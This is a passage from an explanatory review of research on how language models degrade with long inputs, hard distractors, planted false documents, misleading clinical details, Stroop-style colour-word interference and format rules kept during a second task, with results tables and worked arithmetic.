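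The task also changed with length. All the SQuAD texts fill less than 10% of the window, and the NarrativeQA texts fill 20% or more. This switch cannot have directly caused the drop at 40%, but it makes the flat scores before the drop hard to interpret, since they come from two different tasks. Within NarrativeQA, each length has its own stories and questions. Film scripts tend to be shorter than books, so the stories and questions on either side of the drop may differ in more than text length. Dhara and Sheth avoided this problem by asking the same questions at every length.

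The method for locating the threshold adds further doubt. Before searching for it, the researchers removed every answer that scored exactly 0 or 1. Their scoring rule gave a 1 to any answer that contained the full reference answer, so they removed the clearest successes along with the complete failures. They then used five detection methods, which gave estimates from 41.8% to 45%. This agreement is weak support for the threshold, because all five methods searched only between 30% and 60% of the window and four used the same filter.

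The paper also claims that theory predicts the threshold. Qwen models represent position by rotating pairs of numbers a little further with each token. The paper uses a rotation of 0.0001 radians per token, which completes a full turn in about 62,800 tokens (2π ÷ 0.0001), or 48% of the window. But the paper's formula multiplies that figure by 0.4 to 0.5, which would put the threshold at 19% to 24%. The rotation speed is also wrong. It corresponds to a setting of 10,000, but *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* gives the model's setting as 1,000,000, at which the slowest rotations take millions of tokens to complete a turn.

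Qwen's developers have published RULER scores by input length for several of their models. RULER is a set of artificial tasks, such as finding facts hidden in long texts. Most of the scores below come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which used YaRN. The last row, from the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025), is for a model built for inputs of up to a million tokens.

| Model | 4K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K |
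|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 96.7 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 97.7 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 97.7 | 96.5 | 93.0 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 91.2 | 82.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 97.5 | 94.8 | 90.8 | 84.5 |

The 7B model lost 7 points between 32K and 64K, the range that contains the reported cliff, and 27 points between 64K and 128K, so its large drop came later than the cliff study found. The other models declined much less, including Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size. The scores in the table come from different tasks than the cliff study used, and the 7B model in the table is the version tuned to follow instructions, so the scores do not rule out a cliff on questions about stories. The cliff remains an unconfirmed result from one model in one set-up.

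### Long inputs in 2026

More recent models still lose accuracy as inputs grow. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of options instead of writing free text. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% at around 20,000. The longer examples are different questions and may be harder, but accuracy also fell on two tests with set lengths of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. On one of these, all three models did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the text.

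Losses can be very large with longer inputs. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash 400 search queries and asked it to identify the relevant documents in a collection. Its first choice was right 95% of the time with 500 documents and 16.2% of the time with 10,000. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether accuracy fell steadily or suddenly. The larger collection probably also includes documents that are easily mistaken for relevant ones, so irrelevant text may not be the only cause.

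*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) combined extra text with a second load, the number of dependent steps in a task, which ranged from 2 to 32. Extra text lowered success at every number of steps, but it did not significantly change how quickly success fell as steps were added. Each doubling of the steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 without extra text and 0.67 with it. On the odds scale, the study found no sign that the two loads together did more harm than their separate effects would predict.

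None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models handle far longer word lists than the 2025 models did, and the input length at which their accuracy starts to fall may have increased by as much.

### What the irrelevant text contains

In *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, Adapala (2025) theorized that each model has a fixed working capacity and predicted that performance would drop sharply when relevant and irrelevant text together exceed it. Adapala tested five models on ICE (Interleaved Cognitive Evaluation), a benchmark of 200 questions that each require several facts. The prompts mixed the necessary passages with irrelevant ones at loads of 20%, 50% and 80%.

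Three of the models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, scored 0% even without irrelevant text, so they could not show a decline under load. Scoring zero on all 200 questions also suggests a problem with answer formats or scoring. GPT-4o fell from 65% to 55%, but about 32% of its outputs lacked a final answer, and 12% remained unusable after Adapala adjusted the prompts and the processing. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which pads arithmetic problems with up to 64,000 tokens of prose, deals with this problem by counting wrong numbers and missing answer lines separately.

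The remaining model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 85% with no irrelevant text and 82%, 78% and 72% at the three loads. Its score fell almost steadily as the load percentage rose, without the predicted sudden drop. If the percentages are shares of the whole text, however, a 20% load has one irrelevant token for every four relevant ones, and an 80% load has sixteen. In that case, relative to the amount of irrelevant text added, the score fell fastest at first.

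Length alone did little harm. When Adapala padded the questions with neutral sentences from literature to match the length of the loaded prompts, Gemini scored 82%, not reliably different from its 85% without padding. The irrelevant passages in the main test, which came from unrelated documents, lowered its score more.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, found a similar pattern in 512 written medical cases. They asked nine models for a diagnosis, then inserted everyday sentences about the patient's hobbies, job or home. A doctor checked a tenth of the cases and judged none of the added sentences medically significant. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 38.9% with no added sentences, 35.4% with one, 29.2% with five and 29.5% with ten, so the decline had stopped by the fifth. When the researchers replaced the ten sentences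 with blank space of the same length, accuracy was 39.0%. With all ten sentences in one block, accuracy was 32.9%, higher than when they were scattered through the case.

Stronger models lost much less. The best of the nine, gpt-oss-120b, fell from 80.9% to 79.4% with ten sentences, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 72.6% to 70.5%. Neither loss is statistically significant on its own, but all nine models got worse, so a small effect on the stronger ones is plausible.

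A model can mistake irrelevant text for evidence, which cannot happen with blank space. In one case, a man developed kidney failure two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart, and the researchers added a filler sentence that mentioned his new granite countertops. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned that granite contains silica and wrongly diagnosed a kidney complication of scleroderma caused by silica exposure. gpt-oss-120b noted in its reasoning that the countertops were not relevant and correctly attributed the kidney failure to cholesterol released during the procedure.

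### Stable averages and changing answers

Meaningless text can change a model's answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) gave eight models 1,690 questions from four test sets. Each model answered every question 20 times with the question alone and 20 times with about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before it, none of which were relevant to the question.

Average accuracy usually changed little, but this was partly because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Suppose a model's chance of answering one question correctly falls from 90% to 60%, while its chance on another rises from 40% to 70%. The average change is zero, although each question has moved by 30 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, and the average fall among the tenth of questions that suffered most. These are some of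 their results, in percentage points:

| Model and test set | Change in average accuracy | Average size of change per question | Average fall in the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

Chance could produce some of this, because a model's answers vary between attempts and picking out the worst tenth afterwards exaggerates the fall. For the last two columns, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of how large each figure would be if the added text had no effect. In a separate check, they used half of the answers to pick the worst-hit questions and the other half to measure the fall. GPT-5.4's fall on MMLU-Pro was then 29.0 points, close to the 26.2 in the table.

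The questions most harmed by the added text differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model were on average uncorrelated with those in another, though each model's own changes were fairly repeatable. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to be affected than others. In GPT-5.4, the changes tended to be larger on questions where its answers already varied, but that variation did not predict whether the added text would help or hurt.

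Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the nonsense from 10 to 10,000 tokens. Even 10 tokens had some effect. GPT-5.4's losses on the worst-hit questions kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Different questions were also affected at different lengths. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the changes in performance on each question at 10 tokens and at 10,000 was only 0.08. An assistant may therefore get a question wrong at one length and right at a greater one, so a tester who lengthens the input until the assistant fails has not necessarily found that question's limit.

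In these tests the models used no reasoning before answering, or as little as their settings allowed. Raising the effort to low made GPT-5.4 much steadier. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut the fall in its worst-hit tenth on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 points to 6.4. But raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce that fall for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

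## Misleading documents and cues

Most pages in the insurance company's file have nothing to do with the leak, but a few could lead an assistant to the wrong date. A report on an earlier leak in the same building is a hard distractor, because it looks like the right page but does not contain the answer. The colleague's note gives a false date. Even a true detail can mislead an assistant that gives it too much weight. In many experiments with material like this, the first small amount causes most of the harm.

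### Varying the share of hard distractors

Gao and colleagues kept the input length fixed and varied the content. They took questions from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, whose questions need only a single fact. Each input contained a passage with the answer among passages without it. To find hard distractors, the researchers ran a keyword search of Wikipedia for each question and used GPT-4o mini to remove any passage that contained the answer. They filled the remaining space with either a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky or random Wikipedia passages. Each passage had about 100 to 150 tokens, and the order was random.

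They raised the share of hard distractors from 0% to 100% in eleven steps, at six input lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and tested 200 examples in each setting. These are the accuracies on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with the repeated sentences as filler:

| Model | 0% hard | 1% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 100% | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 23.0 | 0.82 |
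| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 41.0 | 32.5 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 0.50 |

The drop ratio is the share of the total accuracy loss that occurs in the first tenth of the range, so a straight-line decline would give 0.1. The paper reports 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B, which matches its accuracy results only if the range stops at 90% hard distractors.

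Gao and colleagues call this the "first drop of ink" effect, because one drop can cloud a glass of water. But an input of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 1,000 passages, so the first tenth of the range is about 100 hard distractors. Ten hard distractors, or 1%, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by only 1.5 points and did not lower Qwen2.5-7B's. With 200 examples per setting, a difference of a few points between neighbouring columns may also be due to chance.

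The drop ratio is unreliable when the total loss is small. On HotpotQA with random filler at 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 69.0% with no hard distractors, 67.0% at 10% and 69.5% at 100%, which gives a meaningless ratio of −4. In other settings, much less of the loss occurs by the 10% mark. On PopQA with repeated filler at the same length, the same model fell from 98.0% with no hard distractors to 94.0% at 10% and 80.0% at 100%, a ratio of 0.22. On Natural Questions at 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing at 10%, which at that length is only about three passages. All four models are open-weight and far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

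### Why attention might cause an early loss

A language model sets its attention by giving every earlier token a score, raising *e* to the power of each score, and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The resulting weights add up to 1, so any weight on a distractor is unavailable to the correct passage.

Take the correct passage's weight before the division as 1, and measure everything else against it. Let *a* be the total weight of the distractors if all of them were filler, *b* their total weight if all of them were hard, and *c* the weight of the remaining text, such as the instructions. If a share *p* of the distractors is hard, the correct passage receives this share of attention:

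1 ÷ (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* + *c*)

Hard distractors resemble what the question asks for, so *b* is larger than *a*. The denominator can be rewritten as *D* = 1 + *a* + *c* + *p*(*b* − *a*), which rises linearly with *p*. As *D* rises, 1/*D* falls quickly at first and then more slowly. For example, it falls by 1/2 when *D* goes from 1 to 2, but by only 1/6 when *D* goes from 2 to 3. The slope of 1/*D* with respect to *p* is −(*b* − *a*) ÷ *D*², and the second derivative is 2(*b* − *a*)² ÷ *D*³. The second derivative is always positive, so the curve is convex and steepest at *p* = 0.

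Suppose *b* is 20 times *a*, and both are large enough that the 1 and the *c* hardly matter. Attention on the correct passage, relative to its starting value, is then 1 ÷ (1 + 19*p*). This is 1 ÷ 2.9, or about 34%, at 10% hard distractors and 5% at 100%. About 69% of the total loss therefore occurs between 0% and 10% hard distractors. More generally, if *r* is *b* ÷ *a*, the fraction of the loss in that first tenth is *r* ÷ (*r* + 9).

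Gao and colleagues measured these scores in Llama-3.1-8B, in the few attention heads (units that each compute their own weights) that do most to retrieve relevant text. On average, a hard distractor's tokens scored 5.83 higher than the filler's, which gives each one about 340 times the weight of a filler token. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) also found in *Lost in the Noise* that models focused disproportionately on distractor tokens, especially when they answered wrongly.

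However, accuracy fell more gradually than the formula predicts for attention. With *r* at 340, the formula puts 97% of the attention loss in the first tenth, but only 58% of Llama-3.1-8B's total accuracy loss occurred there. The mismatch is larger at 1% hard distractors, where the measured gap was 8.0 and each hard token had about 2,980 times the weight of a filler token. By the same simplified formula, attention on the correct passage should fall to about 3% of its starting value, but accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.5%.

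One possible reason is that the correct passage still stood out from each individual distractor. Its tokens scored 2 to 3 points higher than those of the hard distractors, which gives each one about 7 to 20 times the weight of a hard distractor's token. A model may be able to use such a passage even when hundreds of lower-scoring distractors together receive most of the attention. Models can also answer some trivia questions from memory, which would help keep accuracy up at high loads.

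An experiment that changed attention directly did not support the theory. The researchers divided Llama-3.1-8B's attention scores by 0.9 before computing the weights, which should shift attention towards the highest-scoring passage, but accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They suggest that the change disrupted a model that had learned to work with unaltered scores.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) uses another argument about attention to predict that accuracy decays towards chance as the number of hard distractors grows. GPT-4o's accuracy fell in the paper's test, but ten trials per condition are too few to establish the shape of the decline.

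### Filtering out the distractors

If most of the loss comes from the first few distractors, removing most of the distractors should help little. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, with random filler at 128,000 tokens, fit this prediction. Accuracy was 65.5% when 80% of the distractors were hard and 66.0% when 10% were. It rose to 71.0% at 5%, 76.5% at 1% and 82.5% at zero.

A real filter also shortens the input, so Gao and colleagues ran a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One filter started with an input of 80% hard distractors and 20% random passages and removed only hard distractors, about 20,000 tokens at a time. The other started with the opposite mixture and removed only random passages. Both cut the input from 131,000 tokens to 27,000.

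As the input shrank to 47,000 tokens, the two filters improved accuracy by nearly the same amount, so most of the gain came from shorter input. Their results differed only at the last step, when the first filter had cut the hard share to 3% and gave better accuracy than the second, which had raised it to 97%. In another test, the researchers shortened the input while holding the hard share at 20%, 50% or 80%, and accuracy rose in much the same way at all three shares.

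These tests began with at least 20% hard distractors, where the curve is already fairly flat, so they provide little evidence about filtering a cleaner input. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping misleading passages out from the start. For the insurance company, that means using a search that returns only pages about the right leak.

### Length and hard distractors together

Gao and colleagues did not calculate an interaction between input length and hard distractors, but they report accuracy for the conditions needed to do so. The table below uses Natural Questions with repeated filler, with short inputs of 4,000 tokens and long inputs of 128,000. Because a short input holds only about 30 passages, the table includes two versions of the combined load, one with about 30 hard distractors and one with about 1,000.

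| Model | Short, no hard | Short, 30 hard | Long, no hard | Additive prediction | Long, 30 hard | Long, 1,000 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.0 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 82.5 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 78.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 57.5 | 51.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.0 | 88.0 | 91.5 | 86.5 | 83.0 | 77.5 |

If load means the share of hard distractors, the fair comparison is between short and long inputs in which all the distractors are hard. Accuracy on the long inputs is then 9 to 25 points below the additive prediction, a large super-additive effect. If load means the number of hard distractors, the comparison is between short and long inputs with 30 hard distractors each, and the shortfall is only 2.5 to 7.5 points. Each of these four gaps could be chance, although all are in the same direction. The multiplicative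 rule predicts the same accuracy or slightly more, so it gives an equal or slightly larger shortfall. Most of the apparent interaction therefore comes from counting 30 passages and 1,000 passages as the same load.

### Whether newer models show the same pattern

In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects with real documents of 10 to 40 pages. They asked 270 questions about a source document, given alone or with two or four others. The extra documents were either on the same topic or drawn at random from the same pool, with similar lengths. GPT-5 mini scored 76.3% with the source alone, 73.7% with two same-topic documents and 70.7% with four. It scored 76.7% with two random documents and 74.8% with four. The loss from same-topic documents was close to linear, with no sign of a large first drop. The effects were also small for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3,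 and in some conditions random documents lowered scores slightly more than same-topic ones.

Lee and colleagues report far larger losses than *MUDDLE* does. They gave seven reasoning models problems from 11 test sets. For the hard distractors, a language model wrote misleading text for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random chat histories, and 48.0 with hard distractors. *MUDDLE* used real documents instead of text tailored to each problem, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

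Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean also makes the losses look larger, because one very low score can pull it down sharply. With an ordinary average, Gemini's relative loss from hard distractors is 29% instead of 38%. The largest loss in the study, 81% for a small DeepSeek model, becomes 45%. Losses varied greatly by task. Gemini fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on one set of questions that combine several documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics.

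In multiple-choice tests, guessing alone can produce a front-loaded curve. *CLEAR* (2026) varied the number of wrong options in medical questions and found that each extra option usually lowered accuracy by less than the one before. A model that guesses shows the same pattern, scoring 50% with one wrong option, 33% with two and 25% with three. Gemma-3 1B's scores on one test set were not far above those levels, at 53.8%, 37.3% and 30.7%. GPT-5.2 scored far higher on the hardest set, and its accuracy fell in an almost straight line, from 90.0% to 83.8% to 78.5%.

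### A single false document

Unlike a hard distractor, a false document supplies an answer to the question. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, assistants that search and read repeatedly before they answer. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent had to find a supplier that held a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. No record named the supplier outright, but the agent could identify it from either of two separate sets of records. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking article that named a different supplier and left everything else unchanged.

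Across the 100 tasks, a misleading document cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy from 96.3% to 26.0%, GPT-5.4's from 81.7% to 15.7% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 88.7% to 1.0%. Agents that adopted the false answer tended to search less and see fewer of the records, though some adopted it even after their searches had returned evidence against it. The test mainly measures whether an agent checks a convenient claim, because the true answer took several steps to work out while the false one took none.

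In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) placed one false article at the top of an agent's first search results in an invented web of thousands of articles. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the model could still search for and read the truthful articles.

Both experiments compare no false documents with one, so neither shows how the effect changes as more are added. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested up to five false documents. They ran 100 research tasks on six combinations of agent software and language model, and counted how many final reports endorsed a particular false conclusion. They also ran the tasks on Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product.

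| False documents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports endorsing the false conclusion, average of six combinations | 0% | 54.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 58.3% |

One misleading document did nearly as much harm as five. The effect on Gemini Deep Research was more gradual, rising from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then staying between 50% and 56% with four or five.

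The number of misleading documents can only change in whole steps, so it cannot show what happens between zero and one. Credibility provides a finer scale. With three documents in the style of research papers, the six combinations adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the supposed source was a prestigious institution, 57.7% when its standing was medium and 46.2% when it was low. Gemini Deep Research's rates were 54%, 46% and 8% respectively, so it largely ignored weak sources but often accepted moderately credible ones.

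Timing mattered more than position in the search results. Adoption was 40.5% when the false documents arrived before the research began and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Moving them up or down the results changed adoption by less than two percentage points on average, which suggests that the top position in Shah and Ozgur's test may not have been essential.

The models could recognise these documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools, including the three that later ran the agents, had all judged it misleading. The agents still adopted the documents' conclusions during longer tasks. In one of the two agent programs, telling the agents to verify evidence reduced adoption from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

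### One detail in a medical case

Accurate evidence can also mislead. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar studied the effect of a single accurate detail that suggests a less likely diagnosis. They wrote 100 medical cases, each in two versions that differed only in that detail. In one case, the first version describes a 22-year-old man who has had a fever, a cough and muscle aches for five days, and the intended answer is an upper respiratory infection. The second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago, which suggests malaria. Both versions offered the same four diagnoses and asked for the most probable.

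The researchers tested 22 models and compared them with 47 clinicians, including eight medical students, on 21 of the cases. The frontier models in the table are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Group and cases | Chose the suggested diagnosis: no detail | With detail | Chose the intended diagnosis: no detail | With detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, 21 cases | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
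| All models, 21 cases | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Frontier models, 21 cases | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |
| Frontier models, all 100 cases | 22.6% | 50.7% | 65.2% | 44.7% |

Every model chose the suggested diagnosis more often than the clinicians did, but the effect was unusually large on the 21 shared cases. The misleading detail lowered the frontier models' accuracy by 60 points on those cases, compared with about 20 points on the full set. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, which might otherwise have prevented some of the errors.

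The result depends on whether the intended answer is still right once the detail is added. Suppose a virus is 200 times as likely as malaria in a young man with these symptoms, and a recent trip to Nigeria is 50 times as common among malaria patients as among virus patients. The trip reduces the odds in favor of a virus to 200 ÷ 50, or 4 to 1, so a virus is still the best answer. If the trip were 400 times as common, malaria would be twice as likely as a virus. Physicians on the study team removed cases where they thought the detail changed the answer. The clinicians' high score independently supports the intended answers only for the versions without the detail, because barely more than half of their answers matched when it was included. The format is also narrower than medical practice, where a doctor can think a virus is more likely and still test for malaria.

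One explanation for the models' behaviour is their training text. In 2023, *The Role of Large Language Models in Medical Education* described a pneumonia case in which ChatGPT gave too much weight to a possible encounter with birds at a zoo. The paper suggested that rare diseases appear more often in exam questions, which are probably part of the training text, than in real clinics. A model trained on such questions could learn that a mention of travel or animals is usually the key to the answer.

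*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) inserted misleading evidence into 318 diagnostic cases, keeping its type and format the same but varying how strongly it pointed to the wrong diagnosis. Strong evidence lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than weak evidence.

Instructions could increase or reduce the effect. Nadkarni and Omar told models to prioritise common causes and not to treat details such as travel as decisive unless they materially changed the probabilities. With this instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 was about as accurate with the detail (75.0%) as without it (74.8%). The instruction named the kinds of detail used in the test, so a more general warning might help less.

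The opposite instruction, to give substantial weight to unusual details and to rare, serious diseases, can be combined with the misleading detail to test two pressures together. Across all 100 cases, the frontier models' accuracy was 65.2% with neither pressure, 42.7% with the instruction alone, 44.7% with the misleading detail alone and 23.5% with both. The additive rule predicts 22.2% for both, and the multiplicative rule predicts 29.3%. The combined harm was therefore close to the sum of the separate harms and counts as super-additive only under the multiplicative rule.

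## Two demands at once: colour-naming lists and remembered instructions

Two demands on an assistant can interfere with each other even when all the information it has is correct. They may call for different responses to the same words, or the assistant may have to keep following one instruction while it works on something else. Psychologists have long studied this kind of interference in people, and several research groups have adapted their experiments for language models.

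The best-known of these experiments is the Stroop task, which dates from the 1930s. People see colour words in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour while ignoring the word. If the word RED appears in blue ink, the right answer is "blue", but reading is so automatic that "red" comes to mind first. People usually still answer correctly. However, as *Electrophysiological Explorations of the Bilingual Advantage* explains, they take longer over a mismatched word than over a coloured string such as XXXX, and they are faster when the word and the ink match.

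### Naming ink colours in longer lists

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave the Stroop task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, first posted in March 2025 and published in PNAS Nexus in June 2026. Each prompt contained an image of 1 to 40 words, and the model had to either read the words or name the ink colours. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, describes five kinds of list: colour words in matching ink, colour words in mismatched ink, a mix of both, office words, and strings of the letter X.

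TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that, on lists of colour words printed in mismatched colours, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with 5 words, 57% with 10, 22% with 20 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% with 20 words and 24% with 40. People stay at around 95% even in tests that last up to an hour. These figures cover only accuracy, and people stay accurate by answering more slowly.

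GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 7 points per added word between 5 and 10 words, 3.5 between 10 and 20, and less than half a point between 20 and 40, so most of its decline came by 20 words. Claude's decline looks more like a threshold, since *AI fails classic attention test* in PNAS Nexus describes its scores as stable up to 20 words. But the researchers tested no lengths between 20 and 40 words, so Claude's accuracy could have fallen steadily by 2.6 points per word or collapsed within a few words. All-or-nothing marking does not seem to have caused either model's drop, because the researchers scored the share of words each model got right.

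The strings of X's make this a test of combined loads because they show the effect of list length without mismatched words. Both models named the colours of those strings almost perfectly, so length alone did little harm, and the models could evidently see the colours and keep their place. Mismatched words alone lowered GPT-4o's score by about 9 points in a list of five. The additive and multiplicative rules both predict about 90% for a long, mismatched list, but GPT-4o scored 15% at 40 words, which is a very large super-additive effect. The matching lists are a weaker control, because a model that reads the words instead of naming the ink gets every answer right.

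A list of 40 mismatched words contains eight times as many conflicts as a list of five, so the researchers increased list length and the number of conflicts together. The mixed lists suggest that the number of conflicts doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. They contained fewer mismatched words than fully mismatched lists of the same length, yet accuracy on the mismatched words fell to nearly zero. Reading gives the right answer for matching words, which may have led the models to read every word instead of naming its colour. Dolan reports 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude on long mismatched lists, but these figures probably belong to the mixed lists.

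### Whether the architecture is to blame

Both models are transformers, the design behind almost all large language models. A transformer weighs each part of its input against the others, and Patel and colleagues argue that nothing in the design can enforce a goal, such as "name the ink", from the outset. People can use executive control to suppress reading for as long as the task lasts. Patel told Dolan that a transformer's attention can impose only a "soft constraint" on reading, which fails as the list grows. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes this as a fundamental limit of transformers.

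TechRadar reports that in September 2025 Patel and colleagues ran a smaller test on three newer models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1) and found only slight improvements. However, GPT-5 in its Thinking mode could solve the task perfectly by writing and running a program. Patel regards both code and step-by-step reasoning as ways of avoiding the test, much as a person could avoid reading by blurring their vision. That is a fair rule for an experiment on attention, but someone who relies on an assistant needs to know how it performs with its usual tools. Patel also found that some models used code on one occasion but not on another.

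A limit that varies with model size and training fits the results better than a fixed one. On 20-word lists, two transformers scored 22% and 76%. Patel told Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists reliably with more training data, but thought they would be learning one task rather than a general form of control.

*CogBattery* (2026) tested many models on a plain-text version of the task, which removes any difficulty with images. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour matched to 55.5% when they did not, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On mismatched items, models answered with the word instead of the colour 37.6% of the time and people did so 4.2% of the time, a gap of about 33 points. For models with at least 27 billion parameters, the gap was only about 9 points. This suggests that the transformer design alone does not cause the problem, since larger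 transformers came much closer to people.

The wording of the question also affects the results. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) asked models "What color is the word in this image?", which can mean either the ink colour or the colour the word names. Some models named the ink, some repeated the word and some mentioned both. A more specific prompt raised the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to 60%, so the paper concludes that interference persists but depends on the prompt. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) found that models still showed interference when the question was part of the image. The newest models that Patel and colleagues tested date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would do on a list of 40 words.

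### Keeping a format rule during another task

In psychology, *prospective memory* means remembering to do something at a later moment, such as posting a letter on the way home. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, looked for something similar in o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each of 90 prompts gave the model a writing task with a format rule, such as using only capital letters or ending with a set phrase. Mittal then added a second task to the same prompt, which could be a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, an article to summarise, or one, three or five maths problems. A program checked whether the whole response obeyed the rule. These are the results with maths problems:

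| Model | Obeyed the rule: no second task | 1 problem | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86.1% | 83.6% | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.3% | 78.5% | 84.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.9% | 81.9% | 84.4% | 70.4% |

With five problems, every model's score fell by 17 to 20 points, but DeepSeek and Llama obeyed the rule more often with three problems than with one. This increase may not be a real effect. The paper's margins of error imply about 270 responses for one problem, 90 for three and 54 for five, so chance could produce a difference of this size. The smaller sets also cannot include all 90 prompts in each of the three runs, and the prompts they included may have had easier rules.

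Some of the failures look more like a reasonable reading of the prompt than forgetting. In one prompt, o4-mini had to write a rap song that finished with "Peace!" and no further words, then summarise a news article. It ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary underneath, which counted as a failure. In another, it had to give exactly three dog names as bullet points, then solve a maths problem. It gave three names, but the program also counted the four dashes in its working as bullet points.

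Mittal sorted 187 failures in which the model got the second task right. In 169 of them, judging by the category descriptions, the model followed the rule in only part of the response. People given the same prompts might also have applied the rule only to the task it came with.

Compliance fell most for rules about the end of a response. DeepSeek's compliance with one such rule fell by 50 points when Mittal added a maths problem, while all three models continued to follow bans on certain words. A closing phrase can be right at the end of the first task but wrong once a second answer follows it, whereas a ban applies to every word the model writes. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

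Mittal also tried a format that put the rule under a heading marked "important" and ended with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But this format also dropped the original writing task, leaving the model only one task to do while following the rule, so the reminder can't explain the whole increase. In a later experiment that compared the same kinds of prompts with and without a reminder, the reminder raised compliance by only 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points on average and sometimes lowered it.

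### Separating the rule from the chain of problems

The format rule also affected the maths. The table shows accuracy with and without it:

| Model | 1 problem, no rule | 1 problem, rule | 3 problems, rule | 5 problems, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 93.3% | 85.9% | 26.7% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.8% | 84.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
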